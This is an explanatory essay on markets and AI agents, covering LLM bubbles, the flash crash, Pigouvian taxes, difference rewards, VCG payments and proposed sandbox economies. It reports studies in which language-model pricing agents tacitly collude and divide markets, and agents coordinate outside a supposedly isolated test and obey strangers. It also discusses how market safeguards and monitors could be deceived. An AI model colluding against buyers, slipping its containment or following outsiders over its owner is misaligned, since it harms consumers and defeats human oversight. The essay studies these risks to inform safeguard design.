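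Instructions can make bubbles larger or smaller. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, where a share is worth 14, as in Henning's, prices stayed closer to that value when the researchers told every trader to give less weight to recent trends, and moved further from it when they encouraged traders to follow trends. When shares were overpriced, the traders' notes more often described a plan to buy and resell them. But the models' training data probably included descriptions of such experiments, so they may have been imitating familiar stories about bubbles. Telling traders to focus on a share's true value helps most when they can calculate it, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory.

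### The flash crash

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in just over half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official inquiry by two US regulators, which traced the trigger to a mutual fund company. At 2:32 p.m. the company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its target was to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

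High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell very quickly, were among the first buyers, but they did not want to keep the contracts. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, these firms and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them. They soon began passing the same contracts back and forth. According to the official report, as quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

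A program that follows trading volume can respond to reselling as if it were demand. Suppose that 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute and 50,000 in the next, only because traders are reselling the same ones. The program's target, 9% of volume, rises from 900 contracts to 4,500, although no new buyers have arrived.

By 2:45:28 the waiting orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds, and prices then stabilised. The index contract was almost back to its earlier price by 3:08. Meanwhile, more than 20,000 trades in other securities, many for ordinary investors, had gone through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

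Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. In a 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that these traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The seller's exact role is also in dispute. The data company Nanex argued that the seller's program never placed orders for immediate sale, while a later study found that half its orders were for immediate sale. Either way, no trader had to behave unusually for the high-frequency part of the loop to operate, and programs that were harmless on ordinary days made a large sale harder to absorb.

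### Sellers who learn not to compete

Sellers collude when they keep prices high instead of undercutting one another. They usually agree to do this, but collusion can also be tacit, with no agreement. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that simple pricing programs consistently learned to charge high prices without communicating.

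The table shows why undercutting is tempting. It applies their demand model to two sellers with 100 potential customers and a product that costs 1 to supply.

| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| Seller 1 charges 1.66, Seller 2 charges 1.92 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

When both sellers charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, so this is the competitive price. A monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. A seller who cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 gains about 7 in that period. But if the cut leads to even one period in which both charge 1.47, the seller then loses about 11, more than it gained.

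The programs used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the sellers' recent prices. It tries out different prices, often at random in the beginning, and corrects its estimates as profits come in. A punishment can develop as follows:

1. One program happens to cut its price and earns a high profit.
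2. Its rival loses customers and learns that a low price is the better response.
3. The first program's profits fall, which lowers its estimate of what a price cut is worth.
4. Both programs learn to keep prices high after periods of high prices, and to return to them gradually after a cut.

Calvano and colleagues found this pattern of temporary punishment followed by a gradual return to cooperation. They also found it when the sellers had different costs or demand, when the number of sellers changed, and when the market was uncertain. The programs must be able to react to past prices, because otherwise they could not detect a price cut and punish it.

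Critics doubted that this could happen in practice. Q-learning programs need a long and expensive training period, and competitors can easily exploit them afterwards. A company would also have to keep charging experimental prices while its costs and customers changed.

### Language models that set prices

Language models avoid the training problem because companies can buy them ready-made. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms over 300 periods, and repeated this 42 times. Each copy was instructed to maximise long-run profit and could see both firms' past prices. The instructions did not mention collusion or price wars, and did not reveal that the competitor was a computer.

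In half the runs, the instructions repeated the importance of profit. In the other half, they added that charging less than a competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, but were much higher with the first, where total profits came close to a monopolist's. In some runs with the first version, prices exceeded the monopoly level. In those runs, the two sellers could have raised their total profit and helped buyers by cutting their prices slightly.

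The models tended to follow a rival's price cuts and increases, and these responses faded over several periods. One possible reason is concern about price wars. Of the 88,419 sentences in the models' written plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because so few sentences mentioned price wars, this is weak evidence alone. Fish and colleagues tested the idea more directly by resetting a market to an earlier period and replacing one model's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices. Such concerns can therefore raise prices, but the test doesn't show how much of the original increase they explain.

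Fish and colleagues define collusion broadly, as prices above the competitive level that nobody designed the algorithms to produce. High prices might then only mean that the algorithms failed to try lower ones. The pattern of reward and punishment makes this less likely, but the experiment, with two firms, stable demand and no new competitors, is still far simpler than most real markets. The results held up under random noise, differences in demand and firms with different pricing algorithms, and the researchers replicated them with the newer GPT-5.2. They also cite evidence that companies using AI to set prices increased their profit margins faster than others, but better forecasting could explain that without collusion.

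Later experiments have found other kinds of coordination. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes language models, acting as firms, that divided several product markets between them without communicating directly. It also cites a 2026 study by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping assistants. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives collusion as an example of harm that may be hard to predict from the individual agents' properties.

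Tacit collusion fits the definition of an emergent goal because the high price returns after a cut, although each seller aims only at its own profit. The sellers have also solved a problem together, since neither could keep prices high alone. But the buyers lose more than the sellers gain. In the market from the table, raising the price from 1.47 to 1.92 increases the sellers' total profit by about 23 and costs the buyers about 39. The sellers can therefore show collective intelligence as a pair while making the market as a whole less efficient, with allocative efficiency falling from about 99% to 85%.

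### Wants without money and harms without prices

Competition would bring prices down, but it would not help someone who cannot pay. Economists use "effective demand" to mean wants that people have the money to act on. Suppose a seller has one dose of a medicine. Gita needs it to survive and has £50, while Hugo wants it for a mild complaint and will pay £200. An auction would sell the dose to Hugo, and allocative efficiency would be 100%, because it measures the gains from trade in monetary terms.

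In Erin and Farid's market, too, wants counted only in proportion to budgets, so a person with no budget would have had no influence. Willingness to pay is a better guide to need when people have similar amounts of money. Many economists would therefore rather give poor people money than control prices. Giving money keeps the information in prices while changing whose wants affect them.

A trade can also harm people who take no part in it. Suppose a factory can make a product for 3 and a buyer values it at 10, but the smoke from making it does 9 worth of damage to the neighbours. The buyer and the factory gain 7 between them, but the group as a whole loses 2. Economists call the damage an externality, a cost or benefit of a trade that falls on someone outside it and is missing from the price. The factory has to pay for labour and materials but not for the smoke damage, so its asking price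 leaves the damage out, and the trade will go ahead even in a perfectly competitive double auction.

This limits Hayek's argument about tin. Tin users could learn about scarcity from prices because somebody owned the tin and could refuse to sell it. If nobody can charge for clean air, the factory cannot learn from prices that clean air is running out. A tax equal to the damage would correct the price, but someone would first have to measure the damage, which buying and selling the product does not reveal.

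### Whether markets are misaligned optimisers

AI researchers call a system misaligned when it pursues something other than what people want. The computer scientist Danny Hillis has compared corporations to artificial intelligences whose goals can differ from those of the people inside them. The writer Ted Chiang has argued that stories about a machine pursuing one goal at any cost describe how companies already behave.

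The comparison suits a company better than a market, because a market has no equivalent of a board's profit target. A company that profits from pollution may spend money to keep the pollution legal. But in the market as a whole, bubbles, collusion and pollution serve no common purpose, and the bubble in Saxena's experiment lowered every trader's earnings. Calling the whole market an optimiser therefore overstates its unity, though pollution harms the neighbours just as much whether or not anyone intended it.

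Defenders of markets can reply that societies have ways of correcting these errors, such as competition. A colluding seller can profit from a surprise price cut, and high prices attract new firms. Competition works less well when rivals notice cuts quickly or new firms find it hard to enter, and it does nothing about pollution that saves every firm money.

Laws can limit pollution and punish price-fixing, but tacit collusion leaves no agreement for a court to examine. Fish and colleagues found that small changes in innocent-looking instructions had large effects on prices, so reading a company's instructions might not reveal a problem either. They quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

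Consumers can also boycott a company if they know what it has done and can afford an alternative. Their influence still depends on how much money they have, and most people get their money from work.

### Whether economies will keep serving people

A central argument of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is that economies serve people partly because economies need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and for over a century about 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. People have money to buy coffee mostly because someone needs their work. If AI replaces that work, companies could keep producing while wages shrink, and what people want would have less influence on what companies produce.

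Erin and Farid's market shows how this could happen without any hostile act. When each had £1, Erin bought 0.75 units of bread. Suppose Farid now earns £99 from machines while Erin still has £1. If the supply of bread stays the same, its price rises from £1 to £25.50, and she can buy only 0.03 units. If the supply grew more than 25 times, she could still buy 0.75 units, though they would be a smaller share of the total.

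Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction. In "relative disempowerment", people may live comfortably while losing their influence over the economy. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for scarce resources such as land and energy, and many people struggle to meet basic needs. Faster growth would supply more of the goods that machines can make cheaply, but it would not create more land.

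People could live on returns from shares or government payments instead of wages, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge. If Erin owned half the machines, she would keep her influence without working. The outcome therefore depends heavily on ownership and taxation, which trade alone does not settle. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments will reliably protect people, because a state that taxes AI profits needs its citizens' labour less. Companies could also use their growing wealth to influence the laws and public opinion that might restrain them.

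This argument is about incentives, and nobody has yet observed an economy that could do without most human labour. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not require AI systems to cooperate or markets to act as one, so the objection that markets lack unity does not refute it. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. A financial crash or a political backlash could slow AI development before it removed most people's bargaining power. Even without an interruption, voters could tax AI profits or spread the ownership of machines. Kulveit and colleagues worry that by the time most voters see a need for this, companies may already have enough influence to prevent it.

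## How private rewards can be set to serve a chosen objective

Taxes and laws change what a company gains from a decision, but someone who builds a collective of programs can choose each program's entire reward. Economists usually predict an outcome from what traders want, whereas the builder starts with a desired outcome and works out how to reward each member. One good approach is to reward each member for the difference its presence makes to the whole, an idea that also underlies corrective taxes and second-price auctions. This approach cannot make every bargain efficient, and its results are only as good as the objective the designer chose.

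### Two requirements for a reward

In *A Survey of Collective Intelligence* (1999), the NASA researchers David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer asked how to set private rewards to serve a chosen objective in systems where many learning programs act with little central control, such as fleets of planetary rovers. The designer supplies a world objective, which measures how well the whole system does, for example by the quality of the scientific data it collects. This measure always comes from outside the system.

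Their first requirement is alignment. An agent that changes its action should gain from the change only if the world objective rises too. In symbols, if G is the world objective and gᵢ is the reward of agent i, then for any two situations z and z′ that differ only in what i does,

gᵢ(z) ≥ gᵢ(z′) exactly when G(z) ≥ G(z′).

Private rewards can fail to serve the world objective even if the objective rises whenever everybody's reward rises. That condition always holds when the objective is the sum of the rewards, as in the rush-hour traffic example in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*. Every driver wants a short journey and the objective is the sum of those wishes, yet the road still jams. The condition is too weak because it covers only changes that help everyone, whereas a driver who joins a busy road helps himself and delays the rest.

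The second requirement is that an agent can detect its own effect on its reward. The simplest aligned scheme, which gives every agent the value of the world objective, does not meet this requirement when the group is large. Wolpert and Tumer (2001), in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, compare this scheme to stock options, which motivate people better in a small company than in a large one, where an employee can hardly see how their work affects the share price.

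In general, no reward can be perfectly aligned and also depend on nothing but the agent's own action, as Tumer and Wolpert note in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*. The difference reward is a compromise that keeps the alignment and removes much of the noise:

Dᵢ = G(with agent i) − G(without agent i).

Agent i cannot change the second term, so any action that raises its reward by 1 also raises the world objective by 1. Subtracting that term removes much of the other agents' contribution from agent i's reward. Wolpert and Tumer called this reward the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like if he had never been born.

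### Ten agents and two tasks

Suppose ten agents each choose between two tasks. Task A gets crowded, so each of the n agents who choose it produces 10 − n. Task B always produces 3.5 per agent. The world objective is the total output of all ten agents.

| Agents on A | Each agent on A produces | Total for all ten | Difference reward on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 44 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 45.5 | 5 |
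| 4 | 6 | 45 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 42.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 38 | −1 |
| 7 | 3 | 31.5 | −3 |

If each agent keeps what it produces, six choose A. Each of them gets 4, more than the 3.5 it would get elsewhere, while a seventh would get only 3. Total output is 38, but it would be 45.5 if only three chose A.

To find the difference reward on A, compare what n agents produce there with what n − 1 would produce:

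n(10 − n) − (n − 1)(11 − n) = 11 − 2n.

Removing an agent from B lowers the group's total by 3.5, so its difference reward is 3.5. The third agent on A now gets 5 and stays. A fourth would get 3 on A, so it prefers B. The agents therefore settle on the best split, although each considers only its own reward.

The example also shows why giving every agent the total works less well. Suppose six agents are on A, and one tries B just as another agent moves from B to A. The total stays at 38, so an agent rewarded with the total learns nothing from the switch. With the difference reward, the agent's reward rises from −1 to 3.5, and it learns that B was the better choice.

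### The same sum as a tax

The difference reward on A equals an agent's ordinary payoff minus a charge:

11 − 2n = (10 − n) − (n − 1).

The charge, n − 1, equals the harm the agent does to the others on A, since its presence makes each of those n − 1 agents produce 1 less. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou. The HET Website, a reference site on the history of economics, credits him with the idea that governments can use taxes and subsidies to correct such effects.

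Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* starts from the gap between what an investment returns to the investor and what it returns to everyone. One example is a tenant farmer near the end of a lease who takes so much out of the soil that harvests suffer for years. A landlord can correct this by charging for damage and paying for improvements. The payment has to match what an improvement is worth, because a tenant who is paid what it cost will make improvements that nobody needs.

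When the agents are people rather than programs, they mind losing part of their reward. With the charge in place, the three people who move from A to B go from 4 to 3.5. The three who stay on A pay 2 each, and sharing the resulting 6 equally gives each of the ten people 0.6. The people who moved then have 4.1, and everyone is better off than before the charge.

The 0.6 must be a fixed sum, however, because giving each person a tenth of whatever the charge raised would undo part of the correction. A fourth person could then join A, keep 3 after the charge, and receive 1.2 from the larger pot, for a total of 4.2, which is more than the 4.1 from staying on B.

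### Crowded bars and greedy rovers

In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) tested the difference reward on a version of a well-known puzzle about a bar that is fun only when it is neither empty nor packed. Every week, each of 168 learning agents picked one of seven nights. A night with x visitors added x·e^(−x/6) to the world objective. This contribution is highest with six visitors and falls almost to zero in a large crowd.

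When the visitors divided each night's value equally, they spread themselves over the week, overcrowded every night, and did worse over time. In a typical run, the world objective averaged 3.25 with equal division, 6.01 when every agent received the group's total, and 13.05, close to the maximum, with the difference reward. Agents that received the total eventually found the best arrangement, but they needed 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as agents that received the difference reward. The difference reward was also easier to calculate, because an agent needed to know only how many others had come on its own night.

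Later experiments involved longer sequences of decisions. In *Time-Extended Payoffs for Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer and Agogino (2002) had 40 simulated rovers collect tokens of different values on a grid. Rovers rewarded with the value of their own tokens all headed for the richest corner and collected less than rovers moving at random. Rovers given the difference reward did very well. An example with two rovers shows why. One rover can take a token worth 10 that the other would have reached a step later, or it can turn round and collect one worth 5. Taking the 10 earns it a difference reward of zero, because the group would have had that token anyway, so it turns round and the pair collects 15.

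In the most-valuable-corner test, a variant did even better by replacing the agent's action with an average of all the actions open to it, instead of removing the agent. The reward stays aligned because the replacement does not depend on what the agent did. The comparison can also filter out more of the noise.

### Aligned agents can still get stuck

Alignment guarantees only that an agent acting alone cannot raise its own reward while lowering the total. Suppose two robots can carry a large box worth 10 or a small one worth 6, and each box needs both robots. If they are carrying the small box, each has a difference reward of 6. If one robot leaves for the large box, the total and its own reward both fall to zero, so the robots can do better only by switching together.

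The same problem affects road tolls. With a huge number of drivers, each too small to matter, tolls equal to the delay a driver causes always lead to the shortest possible total travel time. *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) studies drivers few enough to affect one another noticeably. With the same tolls, the best arrangement is still an equilibrium, but there may be others. If delays grow linearly with traffic, total travel time in the worst equilibrium can be up to 2.5 times the shortest possible without tolls, and 3 times with them.

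Those figures are for the worst possible road network, and on any fixed network the tolls become optimal as the number of drivers grows. A different toll, which also uses only information about its own road, lowers the worst case to about 2.01. The textbook toll is therefore a sound starting point, but a designer with few agents should check which equilibrium the agents reach.

### When only the agents know what they want

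So far we have assumed that the designer knows what every outcome is worth. This is often realistic for programs because, as Wolpert and Tumer put it, the designer controls their entire "psychology" and does not have to give them a reason to be honest. But people, and programs that act for them, have their own wants and may lie about what they are.

The second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, solves this problem for a single item. Suppose three people value a painting at 10, 8 and 6, and the world objective is the painting's value to whoever gets it. The objective is 10 with the first bidder present and would be 8 without her, so her difference reward is 2. This equals her gain if she wins and pays the second-highest bid. The losers don't change the objective, and they pay nothing. Bidding her true value is her best strategy, for the same reason as in Chang and colleagues'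 auctions.

Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the idea in the early 1970s to choices of almost any kind. Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments work as follows:

1. Everyone reports what each possible outcome is worth to them.
2. The organiser picks the outcome with the highest reported total.
3. Each person pays the harm their presence does to the others, which is the best total the others could have had without them, minus the total the others get in the chosen outcome.

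A person's gain is then their own value, plus the others' total, minus the total the others could have had without that person. The first two terms add up to the world objective, and the person can't affect the third. Each person therefore receives a difference reward, and can best increase it by telling the truth, which helps the organiser find the best outcome.

For example, a hall is free in the morning and the afternoon. Ivy needs it all day and values that at 10. Jack wants only the morning, which he values at 7, and Kim wants only the afternoon, which she values at 6. Giving the hall to Jack and Kim yields the highest total value, 13. Without Jack, the best choice would have been Ivy, at 10. With him, the others get only Kim's 6, so he pays the difference, 4. By the same reasoning, Kim pays 3. Each of them gains 3, the amount by which their taking part raises the total value from 10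 to 13.

The NASA researchers Tumer and Agogino acknowledge that their rewards resemble the work of Vickrey and Groves. Groves meant his payments to make people reveal their values. Tumer and Agogino did not have that problem, but they needed to give their agents a clear signal to learn from, which auction theory mostly did not address.

### Why one buyer and one seller may fail to trade

The hall's owner in this example does not have to be persuaded to take part. A problem arises when both the buyer and the seller have private information. Suppose a seller can supply a good at a cost of 3 and a buyer values it at 10. Under VCG, the buyer pays 3, the cost she imposes on the seller, and the seller receives 10, the value he provides to the buyer. Both have an incentive to report honestly, but someone else has to contribute the missing 7.

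Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that some worthwhile trades can be lost under any rule if the buyer's possible values overlap with the seller's possible costs, so that neither can be sure a trade is worthwhile. In that case, no rule can bring about every worthwhile trade and at the same time give both people reason to be honest and to take part, without outside money.

Suppose the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Under the best rule that needs no subsidy, the two trade only if the value exceeds the cost by at least a quarter. They miss the smaller gains, which amount to about 16% of the total on average. Vernon Smith's classroom markets could still be almost perfectly efficient because the theorem is about one buyer and one seller. With more traders, nobody can move the price much by misstating their value or cost,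 so the loss shrinks.

### Partners and false names

VCG payments make honesty the best strategy for each person acting alone, but two people can gain by lying together. Suppose Jack really values the morning at 4 and Kim the afternoon at 3. Ivy values the hall at 10, so she should now have it. But if Jack and Kim both claim a value of 10, they win it with a reported total of 20. Jack's payment is the value the others would have had without him, which is 10, minus the value they have with him, which is also 10. So he pays nothing, and by the same calculation neither does Kim. They get the hall for free even though it was worth more to Ivy, and the total true value falls from 10 to 7.

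One person can use the same trick with two names. If Lou wants the hall all day and values it at 7, he can register once as a morning customer and once as an afternoon customer, bid 10 under each name, and also pay nothing. An organiser who cannot check identities cannot tell Lou from Jack and Kim. This is a particular danger with software agents, which are easy to copy.

### The cost of leaving someone out

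Every difference reward requires working out how well the group would have done without the agent's actions. In the bar example, this took one line of arithmetic. Wolpert and colleagues avoided harder calculations by removing the agent's actions from the record and leaving everyone else's unchanged, so they did not need to predict how the others would have behaved without the agent.

VCG payments take extra computation, because the organiser must find the best outcome again for each winner, leaving that winner out. When people bid for combinations of many goods, finding the best outcome even once can take too long. An organiser who settles for a roughly good outcome may lose the guarantee that honest bidding is each bidder's best strategy, because that guarantee depends on choosing the best outcome.

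*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, explains that difference rewards for a team of language models need either a repeat run of part of the task without one member or a model that estimates what would have happened without that member. The computation required grows with the length of the record and the number of messages, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026). Designers still want such rewards because they discourage agents from leaving the work to others. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) therefore proposes comparisons that need less computation and can often reuse text the models have already produced.

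A team may also score lower in a second run without one member because of the random choices in that run, rather than because the member is missing. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) proposes keeping the later random choices the same in both runs, so that only the decision under test differs. This requires the agents' tools to give the same answer each time or to store their earlier answers.

Difference rewards also don't add up to the total reward. The three-step task from the credit-assignment markets earned a reward of 10, and every step was essential. Removing any one agent would have lost the whole 10, so the three difference rewards add up to 30. If either of two agents could do a job alone, both get zero, because removing just one of them loses nothing.

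Some designers prefer Shapley values, which average an agent's contribution over every order in which the group could have formed. Shapley values always add up to the total, but they can destroy the alignment between private rewards and the objective. In the example with ten agents, those on A are interchangeable, so their Shapley values are equal shares of what they produce together, or 10 − n each. This is the same as the ordinary payoff, so six agents choose A and the total falls back to 38.

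### Choosing the wrong objective

All these methods assume that the world objective is right. Suppose task A is a research problem, and each agent who works on it also produces knowledge worth 5 to people outside the group, but the designer forgets to count this value.

| | Six agents on A | Three agents on A |
|---|---|---|
| Total the designer measures | 38 | 45.5 |
| Total including outsiders | 68 | 60.5 |

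Without correction, self-interest puts six agents on A, which happens to be the best number. The difference reward moves three of them away, and the designer sees an improvement of 7.5 while the true total falls by 7.5. The agents and the reward formula both work correctly, so agents that learned faster would only lower the true total sooner.

The bar experiment had an odd result of this kind. In the arrangement that scored 13.05, six agents came on each of six nights, and the other 132 all came on the seventh. This arrangement scores well because adding people to an already overcrowded night barely lowers its score. It is an excellent solution to the problem the researchers set, but most of the agents attend the overcrowded night, so a bar owner who cared about the typical customer's evening would have needed a different formula.

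People deliberately exploit badly chosen measures. Pigou describes Irish courts that set fair rents for farmland. A fair rent should have depended on what the land could produce, but the courts often went by what it was producing when the rent came up for review. Tenants therefore had a reason to let their farms run down. In one case, two brothers divided a farm into shares of equal value, and the court cut the rent by 7.5% for the brother who farmed well and by 17.5% for the one who farmed badly.

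Auctions have a built-in objective because they allocate goods by what people will pay, so an auction would give the medicine to Hugo even though Gita needed it more. Wolpert and Tumer make the related point that rewards based on money suit some world objectives and work against others, so a system modelled on an economy will probably perform badly if money works against its objective. A designer who wanted the medicine to go to the sickest person would have to include need in the objective, and then find a measure of need that patients could not fake.

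## Markets proposed and tested for AI agents

Someone who builds a whole team of agents can set every agent's reward, but nobody can do that for agents that belong to thousands of different people and companies. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed steering such agents through markets with built-in safeguards. Experiments have since shown that language models can trade on people's behalf, though they often accept the first offer, and weaker models get worse prices. There is much less evidence about the safeguards, many of which exist only as proposals.

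### Sandbox economies

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets where AI agents trade with one another. In one example, two people's assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation. One person cares most about being near the beach and the other about public transport. One assistant gives way in return for virtual currency from the other, which it can spend later on something that matters more to its owner.

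The researchers sort these economies by whether anyone planned them and by their permeability, meaning how much they and the human economy can affect each other.

| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | A market with monitored links to ordinary businesses | A sealed market for experiments |
| Unplanned | Agents that simply buy and sell in the human economy | Agents that trade mostly with each other because dealing with people is impractical |

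They expect an unplanned, permeable economy unless somebody acts to prevent it. A completely sealed economy would be useless because it could do nothing for people outside. A separate currency for agents would be a compromise. Supervisors could watch the points where people exchange it for ordinary money, and a crash among the agents would then be less likely to spread. But no single company or government controls how permeable the whole economy is, and a company that keeps its agents behind a barrier may lose customers to one that doesn't.

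Businesses are already building such markets. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a network where programs make tiny payments and build lasting reputations without human involvement. It is too early to tell whether these reputations will be reliable.

### Equal budgets and shared missions

In an ordinary market, agents with rich owners can outbid the rest. *Virtual Agent Economies* therefore draws on the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's idea of an auction in which everyone starts with the same amount of money. Each person's agent would receive the same number of credits to spend on shared resources such as computing power, data or priority for urgent tasks.

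The result should pass Dworkin's "envy test", under which nobody prefers someone else's purchases and leftover money to their own. Erin and Farid pass it when each has £1, because either could have bought what the other bought, but fail it when Erin has £2, because Farid would prefer her purchases to his. Equal credits would also have let Gita bid as much as Hugo for the medicine.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal credits do not make agents equally good at bidding, and that a person without an agent gets nothing from the auction. They also point out that a fair division can have a lower total value than an unfair one.

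They suggest that agent markets could also serve public goals, in what they call "mission economies". People would first agree on a goal to act as the world objective, such as reducing plastic pollution, and the market would then pay agents for progress towards it.

Tomašev and colleagues list criticisms of the mission policies that governments have tried. Officials may set a simple target for a complicated problem, consult too few of the people affected, or favour particular industries from the start. An environmental mission might also slow growth in poorer countries. The researchers think software agents may be easier to steer than people, whose motives are more complicated, but warn that agents may find ways to collect rewards without doing the work. They recommend starting with small trials, such as managing a university's energy grid or sharing water among farms.

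### General intelligence in pieces

Most AI safety research assumes that AGI will arrive as a single system, which its developer can test before release. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of weaker agents with complementary skills. For example, four agents might produce a financial report that none of them could write alone: one organises the work, a second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses the trends.

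Their economic argument is that the most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will use many cheaper specialists. In a market, an agent that lacked a skill could buy it from another. General intelligence might then emerge gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a better way to divide up work. It could go unnoticed because no individual agent would have to change. People might be part of it without knowing, for instance by signing documents or handling physical objects.

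The financial report shows that agents can divide labour, but general intelligence requires success across many kinds of task. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the teams that excelled at financial research did badly at planning in Minecraft. The patchwork would also lose some of its advantage if one model became both broad and cheap. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialised models might still be slightly cheaper. Their safeguards could be useful even if they are wrong about AGI, since agents can collude or cause a crash without being generally intelligent.

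The proposal has four layers: market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Each layer is meant to catch what another misses, provided their failures are largely unrelated. That condition may be hard to meet if the traders and the monitoring software run on the same few models, because a trick that works on one could work on the other.

### Keeping the market apart

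Insulation applies whenever an agent tries to reach something outside the market. The agent would have to request data through an approved gateway instead of browsing the web freely. A person would check important actions, such as payments or running code, before they took effect.

Tomašev and colleagues call the main difficulty the "leakage problem". The market is valuable only if agents can affect the world outside it, but any link that lets them do so could also let harm out. The people checking requests might be deceived or have too many to check. If agents sent 10,000 requests an hour and each took a minute to check, the market would need 167 people on duty at all times. A rival market without these checks would be faster and cheaper.

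Designers who rely on insulation also assume that they know every channel the agents can use. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that agents in a supposedly isolated test had coordinated outside any market designed for them.

### A fee on redundant data

Under the proposal, agents would also pay for harm they do to others, on the same principle as Pigou's taxes. Its most detailed example is a shared database that agents search, where duplicate entries clutter the results and make every search more expensive.

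Suppose an agent earns 2p for each summary it adds. A summary that nearly repeats an existing entry costs 100 other agents 0.05p each in extra computing, or 5p in total. The group loses 3p overall, but the agent still earns its 2p, so it will keep adding such summaries. A 5p fee on each one would stop it.

Under the proposal, software would compare each new entry with the database's verified entries before accepting it. An entry that was 95% redundant would carry a high fee, and new, verifiable information a low one.

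Similarity is only a rough guide to harm. If two laboratories independently measure the same quantity, the second report makes the result more trustworthy even if it repeats the first almost word for word. Tomašev and colleagues accept that redundancy is sometimes useful and that each kind of problem would need its own way of estimating the value of information.

An agent could also avoid the fee by making up a false claim that resembles nothing in the database. A fee based on similarity alone would favour that claim over a true statement that other agents had already made. Requiring new information to be verifiable solves this only if the software can check facts, which is much harder than comparing texts.

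A smaller charge on every message could discourage agents from flooding the market with offers and requests. Clark's *Import AI 447* describes the experiment *Agents of Chaos*, in which a user told two agents to post a message whenever the other one did. They kept this up for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. A charge would have stopped them once their money ran out. But it would also make useful messages more expensive, and the language-model traders in Galanis's experiment were reluctant to share their clues even when messages were free.

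### Bonds and reputations

Safety checks take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to reckless ones. Suppose a careful agent can do a task for £1.20 and a reckless one for £1.00, but the reckless agent causes £10 of damage in 5% of its tasks. Including the damage, the reckless agent costs £1.50 per task on average, but a customer who can't tell the two apart will choose it because it charges less. Economists call this adverse selection. Tomašev and colleagues regard it as a critical risk and propose bonds and reputations to counter it.

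An agent would have to deposit a bond before taking on a high-risk task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the bond would go to the injured party or an insurance pool. With a £10 bond and an overseer that caught every case, the reckless agent would lose an average of 50p per task and could no longer undercut the careful one.

If the overseer caught only a third of the cases, the average loss would fall to about 17p. The reckless agent's total cost would then be £1.17, and it would win the business again. Raising the bond to £30 would bring the average loss back to 50p, but it would also make the overseer's mistakes more expensive. If the overseer wrongly blamed the careful agent in 1% of its tasks, that agent would lose an average of 30p per task. A larger bond would also exclude agents with little money, however safe they were.

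Reputations would help customers recognise careful agents and pay more for them. *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests digital certificates for this. A marketplace could sign a record of a seller's completed sales, and a buyer could check the signature, though the record is only as trustworthy as the marketplace. If an agent broke the rules, the market could cancel its credentials and freeze its bond.

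A banned agent might come back under another name, just as Lou could bid for the hall under two names. The researchers would therefore tie every agent's identity to a verified legal owner. Some schemes that benefit individuals would also require proof that each account belonged to a different person.

Even a genuine identity doesn't guarantee that the owner controls the agent. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* mostly obeyed strangers whose requests did not look harmful, so an honest owner could lose a bond because somebody else misled the agent. An owner could also replace the model behind an agent but keep the agent's name, and the agent's good record might then be a poor guide to its future behavior.

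### Circuit breakers and capability caps

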